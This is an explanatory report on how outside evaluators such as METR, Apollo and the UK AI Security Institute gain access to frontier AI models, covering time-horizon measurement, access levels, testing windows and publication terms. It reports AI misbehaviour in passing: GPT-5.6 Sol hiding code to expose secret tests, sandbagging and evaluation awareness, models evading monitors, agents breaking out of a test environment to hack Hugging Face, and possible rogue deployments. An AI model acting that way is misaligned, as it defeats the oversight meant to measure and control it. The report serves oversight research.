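# Outside evaluators' access to frontier AI models: why it falls short and how it could be secured

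## What outside evaluators measure and the access it takes

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build these models and test their own for dangerous abilities before release. Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that run their own tests or review the developer's claims. They give governments and the public a check on what a company reports about itself, and they can find problems that the company's own testing missed.

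How much an evaluator can find out depends on what access a company gives. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but companies also run internal models that outsiders cannot reach. They usually hide or summarise the text a model writes while it reasons, and they keep most facts about training to themselves.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that says it is funded by donations. It studies whether AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) could escape human control. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, it looked at two ways this could happen. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other was "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and defends the resources it needs to run independently of humans.

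By September 2026, METR was asking more about the companies themselves. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the model can help answer the first question, but evaluators can't settle the second by prompting the model, because it concerns what had already happened at Anthropic.

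Two other private evaluators are Apollo Research and SecureBio. Apollo tests for deception, meaning that a model hides its aims or behaves well only when it expects someone to check. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates this work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in 2025, but Apollo raised the concern that awareness of the test might explain them (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). SecureBio works on biological risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it alongside METR and the consulting firm Accenture.

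The best-documented government evaluator is the UK's AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post under the old name, set out four areas of work: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, autonomous behaviour, and the strength of a model's safeguards. A state body can bring in national security information that a nonprofit does not have. The institute also uses slower methods than automated tests. Domain experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model, and "uplift" studies compare people working with the model against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute sorted its testing into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Manual work takes another week or two. Full expert testing takes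 several weeks, and the institute reserves it for large jumps in capability or worrying early results. It judged the science too young for an evaluator to certify any system as safe.

### One measurement from start to finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing successfully. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, and each of its steps requires something from the developer.

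It starts with a suite of tasks. The original suite had 170, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a second or two. A mid-length task, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes an hour. The longest include research problems that take eight hours and a few tasks that take up to 30. A computer can score every task.

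Next, researchers time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

Then the model attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. METR tunes this set-up on a few practice tasks that are not part of the real test. Kwa and colleagues ran each task about eight times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, reports six runs per task and about 1,000 in total. Each run counts as a success or a failure. When a task yields a graded score, the pass mark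 is based on human performance, such as the average score people reached in about eight hours.

The last step fits a logistic curve, which turns task length into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The quantity x is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success, p, to the chance of failure. When t equals h, x is zero and p is one half. Every doubling of task length lowers x by β.

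If the fit gives a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 4-hour task, 33% for an 8-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by the slope gives 1.98, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours halved almost twice, or about 1 hour. This is in line with real data from Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The slope matters as much as the 50% horizon. With a slope of 1.4, the same 4-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours and would be much more dependable.

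The time horizon is easy to misread. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes, and a model often finishes several times faster. The human times also reflect people who are new to the work. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held in general, an insider could do a "4-hour" task in about 13 to 48 minutes. The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

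The same post put the error bars at roughly a factor of two each way, so an estimate of 4 hours is compatible with 2 or 8. The error bars widen as models improve, because locating the 50% point requires some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. When a model solves nearly everything in the suite, there are too few failures to estimate that point precisely, and METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

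### What the developer has to supply

Evaluators first need access to the model. METR can test a public model without asking the developer. For an unreleased model, the developer has to provide access, and METR has to set up access controls and debug whatever is new in the interface. The model also has to stay available for retesting. When METR moved in January 2026 to a larger task suite built on testing software from the UK institute, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

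Evaluators also need a large usage allowance. Companies meter usage in tokens, which are fragments of text a few characters long, and METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million of them per attempt. A thousand attempts at that limit would use 32 billion tokens. Short tasks need almost none of this, and METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, but an evaluator on an ordinary customer's rate limit could not run such a test in the short time available. A time-horizon measurement normally takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days with Opus 5.5. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

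Evaluators also ask for versions without safety filters. They record a refusal as a failure, so the results don't show whether the model was unable to do the task or only unwilling. A criminal who got past the filters could use any ability the refusals had hidden. The UK institute therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on the evaluator's own examples. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied both the final version and what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version.

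The raw chain of thought, the full reasoning text a model writes before it answers, helps evaluators detect cheating and sandbagging. A model cheats when, for instance, it extracts the hidden answer to a test, and it sandbags when it fails on purpose. Either one distorts the estimate of its abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Reasoning text often reveals such behavior. In tests described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), models that were trying to evade an automated monitor nearly always wrote out their plan.

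But if a developer has penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may have learned to leave them out, and their absence from its written reasoning proves little. Only the developer knows whether that happened. So METR asked OpenAI for assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to raise performance sharply, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements but assumed they were true and based its assessment on them.

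During 2026, evaluators began to rely on information of this sort where they had previously relied on tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, so it relied on the general trend and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, with its own tests as a complement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

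### A taxonomy of access

Evaluators and companies long had no common vocabulary for describing access, so "we gave outside experts access" could mean almost anything. Charnock and colleagues proposed one in January 2026, partly to clarify what "appropriate" means in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They separate three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

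Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With **black-box** access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count access to raw chains of thought, helpful-only versions of the model, and snapshots from different points in training as black-box, because none of these exposes the model's internal computations. **Grey-box** access adds some internal signals and controls, such as log-probabilities (the likelihoods the model assigns to each possible next token) and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. **White-box** access is full access, so the evaluator can read and alter the model's internal activations, use its gradients (the signals that steer training), and retrain it towards any objective.

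Deeper access, such as to log-probabilities, makes rare behaviors easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once, while one who can read log-probabilities sees the one-in-a-thousand figure directly. More generally, black-box tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it held back, or that the evaluator prompted it badly. Fine-tuning the model or examining its internals helps to distinguish these explanations.

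The information dimension covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards, each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. Even the minimal level can change how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, may show that the model refused because of an instruction and not because it lacked the knowledge to answer. Charnock and colleagues adopt the EU code's figure of 20 business days for evaluation time. They argue that evaluators given one to three weeks rely on existing tests and find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

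They then bundle the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: querying before release, training snapshots, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards and their performance, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; obvious vulnerabilities |
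| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Tool configurations and settings, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of capability; targeted stress tests of safeguards |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, retraining towards any objective, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimates of the capability ceiling; checks on the developer's reported results |

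Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases that are significantly more capable, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. They think the companies could offer AL2 now.

The scheme is useful, but its levels are less precise than they look in the table. AL2 requires "substantial" information but no more about training data than AL1, because no company appeared to have disclosed more. The claims for AL3 are partly a forecast. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, and the evidence for those methods came from models whose weights anyone can download. Real evaluations also don't fit neatly into one level. METR's September work on Mythos 5.1 had half the time that AL1 requires, yet it included an interview with company staff, which the scheme doesn't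 cover. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company short of time can partly make up for it by giving evaluators richer information or deeper access. But they doubt that these dimensions can truly replace one another, since a hidden backdoor stays hard to find from outputs alone, however many documents the evaluator reads.

### Model, information and publication

Charnock and colleagues designed the taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities, and its information dimension is mostly about the model. Evaluators now ask for more than information about the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They separately provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. After OpenAI's agents broke out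 of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, METR called for even broader access for outside accident investigators. They would be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

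It helps to distinguish model access (permission to run or inspect a model) from information access (permission to see non-public facts about the model and the company). An evaluator can have a lot of one and little of the other. METR based its September 2026 view of Claude Mythos 5.2 on API access and some information supplied by Anthropic. When METR (2026) published that view in November, it referred readers to a later assessment of the same version of the model for its broader understanding, which rested on "much more internal information".

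The right to publish is separate from both, and the taxonomy leaves it out. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement. No developer supplied inside knowledge for those reports or could veto any part of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, METR had the raw chain of thought and accounts of internal incidents, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

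The gap between what METR saw and what it could publish was widest in the later Anthropic assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on deep access to internal information, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

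## Where outside evaluators lose sight of the newest models

No company is publicly known to have withdrawn METR's access to its models. METR's dated list of posts from June 2023 to November 2026 includes no announcement of a withdrawal, and several companies gave METR deeper access during 2026. A refusal might never become public, since much of this work happens under confidentiality agreements. But most known gaps in evaluators' access arose because a company never offered access, offered it late, or offered it for only a few days.

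METR's access seems to have survived two security incidents at METR itself. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key to one company's public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for a way into frontier models. METR alerted the company affected by the theft, and in its account of the two incidents it doesn't mention any company cutting off its access (METR, 2026). The only interruption it describes came when METR itself switched off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the May attack had reached.

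### How access changed after 2023

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. A 2024 survey of the companies' public statements found no sign that METR had received special access since then. It found only one recent case of a company sharing a model before release with an outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK institute minimal access. A correction to the survey added Google's outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which testers could turn the safety filters down or off. The survey did not count red-teaming, in which a company invites individual experts to look for dangerous behaviour for perhaps ten hours each, whereas evaluators bring test suites that can take thousands of hours to build.

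METR's own list of evaluations is consistent with the survey. It shows no joint work with a company for almost 17 months, between a report on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and one on GPT-4o in August 2024, although OpenAI says its outside testing has expanded since GPT-4. The companies' reluctance may not fully explain the gap. By one participant's account, Anthropic was rebuilding its systems during the early collaboration, which made it hard to keep a model running for METR with proper access controls, and the contacts at both organisations kept changing.

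Since August 2024, METR has listed 11 evaluations done in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026 the work also moved beyond testing individual models. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with the nonprofit Redwood Research. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (the company's argument about how dangerous its models are), METR read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all shared internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

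So the 2024 survey no longer describes METR's position at the leading American companies. But each of these arrangements was voluntary, and other evaluators have had more difficulty.

### Access that evaluators did not get

In April 2026 the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking abilities. After six hours of expert work it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

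The same month, Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to American organisations and the UK institute. Transformer noted reports that even CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had no access. CISA doesn't evaluate models for the public, but it has an obvious interest in the model's abilities, which it could not examine without access.

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations that put outside staff to work inside the company. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms looked much more restrictive than the pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research lab Transluce, describes six weeks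 on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce said this was not comparable to employee-level access.

Apollo's pilot was larger, with six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them during training, testing and internal use. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But OpenAI described the access as including models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company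 can supply many kinds of record that cover only a small part of the process. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, so this looks more like a dispute over scope than a withdrawal.

Some companies may never have offered outside evaluators any access. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an AI Safety Index, compared the terms that eight developers gave to outside evaluators. It listed Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned", which means only that it had found no disclosed arrangement. Meta took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* a few months later.

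A missing METR result doesn't necessarily mean that a developer refused access. In May 2026, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity, skips some releases, and doesn't present its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Models in use before outsiders test them

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its public release. That timing suits products that mainly endanger their customers, as with crash tests for cars, but METR argued in January 2025 that powerful AI can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. An employee could misuse the model for personal or ideological reasons. The model itself, working as an agent on the company's systems, could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance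 by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms that have already happened.

METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure from the start. It also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can take a model off the market or stop using it internally, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It asked for better security and monitoring, more openness about unreleased models, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It considered pre-deployment testing necessary but insufficient. METR conceded that openness can conflict with security, since thieves have less reason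 to go after a model they don't know about.

Company practice at the time varied. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's external safety tests of GPT-5 finished after the model was in broad internal use. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said theirs had finished before that point, but both claims come from their own survey answers.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave METR's argument a concrete example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught incidents like this one, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, an evaluator who has only a copy of the model can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

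METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was partly a response to this gap. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the assessments to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was due. Most of the public evidence still comes after a model's release. For instance, Kinniment and colleagues based their November 2026 findings on tests of public models.

### Short testing windows

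Even when companies provide early access, it is often brief. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the initial research, with human spot checks and corrections. The table gives the main entries, and the last row adds two later METR evaluations.

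| Model | Date | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
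| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days each |

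None of these periods clearly reaches the EU code's 20 business days. GPT-5 comes closest, since four weeks contain 20 weekdays, but it is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day. The list includes only disclosed testing periods, so it may not represent the industry. It does show that testing periods at the two most open companies have not steadily lengthened. The UK institute had 8 days with Opus 4.5 and, less than three months later, 3 working days with Opus 4.6.

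Apollo also received two versions of Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026, before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop and decided to give no formal assessment, so the public got no finding even though Apollo had access.

When an evaluator does report a result, rushed testing tends to understate the model's abilities. A six- or seven-day window leaves METR little time to fix broken tasks or find a set-up that suits the model. After testing o3 and o4-mini, METR said it expected that the models would have scored higher with more effort to draw out their abilities, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

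Early access can also mean access to an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. Later training can raise a model's abilities or change its behaviour, so an evaluator has to choose between testing early and testing the version the public will get. OpenAI gave evaluators both early versions and release candidates of GPT-5, which largely avoids the problem if the evaluators have time to test both.

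### Hidden reasoning and undisclosed training

METR's security rules give a rough idea of what companies guard most closely. METR puts hidden reasoning in the same category as access to unreleased models. It puts details of architecture and training, release dates, and internal incidents in a more sensitive category.

METR was able to see the reasoning of some models in 2026, including Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator who tests a model after release, as an ordinary customer, usually can't see its reasoning but may still catch crude cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests, and an evaluator could find such code without reading the model's reasoning. Access to the reasoning matters more when a model's actions show no sign of cheating. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, which suggests that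 the model's behaviour under test may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

Training details matter for a similar reason. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, but said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. Such a model might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not determine which, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The scope of Apollo's OpenAI pilot also matters, because records from one part of one model's training may not show where a behaviour came from.

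### Company terms and approval before publication

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison shows how much the terms of access differed, though much of the comparison relies on what the companies said about themselves.

| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest period reported | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release version | No maximum given; the UK institute started a week before release | After company review and possible redaction |
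| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Version without refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks | Free for tests of the released model; prior approval for pre-release work |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box access with filters off | Three to five weeks | No right stated; company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review or possible redaction |
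| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Version without refusal training or filters | Not stated; no limit on queries | Free after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The stated terms xAI and Z.ai offered were among the best. But xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them what they found, and Z.ai worked with an academy belonging to China's industry ministry. Google didn't name its outside testers either, and it paid them. Anthropic and OpenAI named theirs, which makes their shorter testing periods easier to check and criticise. None of the entries mentions access to a model's raw chain of thought or its internal activations, both of which the EU code lists as examples of adequate access.

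Company approval before publication remained normal in METR's work through 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. These arrangements give the companies influence over what appears and when, though how much they change what readers learn is disputed. METR's own policy adds to the delay, because METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind.

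### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

A short testing window, delayed publication and the limits of the test together limited outside evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test an early version of the model, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

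METR added the result for Mythos Preview to its public page on 8 May, 38 to 68 days after the test, depending on when in March it took place. In late April, the page had new entries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Mythos Preview.

The figure was also close to the most that METR's tasks could measure, and METR added its 16-hour reliability warning on the day the figure appeared. The top of the scale was already uncertain because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR needed more hard tasks, which more time with the model would not have supplied. By June METR was testing Claude Mythos 5, which generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve.

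### What a delay costs

A rough calculation shows how far a public time horizon can fall behind. Suppose a company's newest internal model is L days ahead of the newest model with a published measurement, and that time horizons double every D days. The internal model's horizon is then longer than the public figure by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a lag of 120 days and a doubling time of 105 days, the internal model's horizon would be longer than the published figure by a factor of 2^(120/105), or about 2.2. If the published figure is 4 hours, the internal model's horizon would be about 8.8 hours. METR's January 2026 task suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which lowers the factor to about 1.9 and the internal model's horizon to about 7.5 hours. With the seven-month doubling time that METR originally reported for 2019 to 2025, the factor would be only about 1.5.

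This assumes that the trend holds and that the newer model follows it. A single model can be well above or below the trend, and METR warns that the trend itself is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The 120 days are also an assumption. For Mythos Preview, the 38 to 68 days between test and publication imply a factor between 1.2 and 1.6. METR dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later, which implies a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. Both lags are counted from METR's test, so any earlier internal use would make them longer.

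For Mythos Preview, even a 120-day lag would matter less than the imprecision of METR's estimate. The top of the confidence interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of 2.7 doublings, or roughly nine to twelve months of progress at the two recent doubling times. But the estimate could be too high or too low, whereas a delay always makes the public figure too low when the trend is rising.

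## The case for negotiating access with the companies

Most gaps in evaluators' access exist because a company hasn't offered more, so the simplest remedy is to ask for more and agree on terms. METR has relied mainly on this approach, and Anthropic has gone further with it than any other company. Neither presents voluntary agreements as a permanent solution. The case for them is that they can help before any law does.

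An agreement can start as soon as both sides sign it. In November 2025, METR announced a plan to assess AI companies' risks at regular intervals (METR, 2025), and by mid-February four companies were taking part in a trial. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and on 15 October it announced that a METR team had begun work. By contrast, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon.

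Companies and evaluators can also change the terms from one project to the next. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later, its staff had desks and computers at the company. By contrast, a law written in 2025 would probably have required tests of each model before release, because that was the standard practice. METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to evaluate the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended.

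Negotiation can give evaluators access to material that nobody outside the company could otherwise see. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic on what basis it had redacted METR's assessment of its research. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, but METR's staff had still seen evidence that a parliamentary committee could not get by asking.

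Finally, pilots can show regulators what to require. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. Her reasons were that companies don't make structured, standard safety claims that an auditor could check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. If that is right, a law passed today could require companies to admit evaluators but could not specify in much detail what the evaluators should check. Pilots are one way to find out, and METR can pass on what it learns about methods to the European AI Office, which it assists on technical matters. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that the evidence has to become public, because nobody can develop standards from opaque judgments. Negotiated access has given evaluators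 much more evidence than it has given the public.

### The Frontier Risk Report, step by step

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was the broadest trial of the approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

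Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. One challenge required agents to hack METR's infrastructure, and another required them to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR also collected incidents of misbehaviour from public documents and private company reports.

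The companies gave METR some information that it could not have obtained by testing. METR concluded from what they said about their models' architecture that the best model at each company could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Both points supported METR's view that a company could probably catch misbehaviour by monitoring what its models write as they reason. An outsider can test how a model performs without written reasoning, as METR did on four benchmarks, but such a test can't show that the architecture rules out long chains of unwritten reasoning.

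METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions in response. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

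A company could also withdraw for any reason before it had approved any non-public information for the report, and in that case METR would not disclose that it had taken part.

METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three needed to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

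METR openly acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It marked only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions, so companies removed some interesting supporting detail without any note in the text. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

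These concessions probably made it easier for four rivals to join, but they also limit how the report can be used. Readers can learn a good deal from it about the industry as a whole, but a regulator, customer or employee can't use it to find out which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

### What METR offers and what it accepts

METR has to offer companies something in return for access, and much of what it offers is confidentiality. It sorts its information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved with a non-public model know about it, including which company built it, and they refer to it by a codename.

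In October 2026 METR published its principles for these engagements as *Our approach to working with AI companies*. METR may accept redactions but wants the right to tell readers about them. This is the principle most visible in its later reports, and its November assessment of Anthropic's research opened with a statement about redactions. METR also commits to disclosing any conflict of interest it could not remove.

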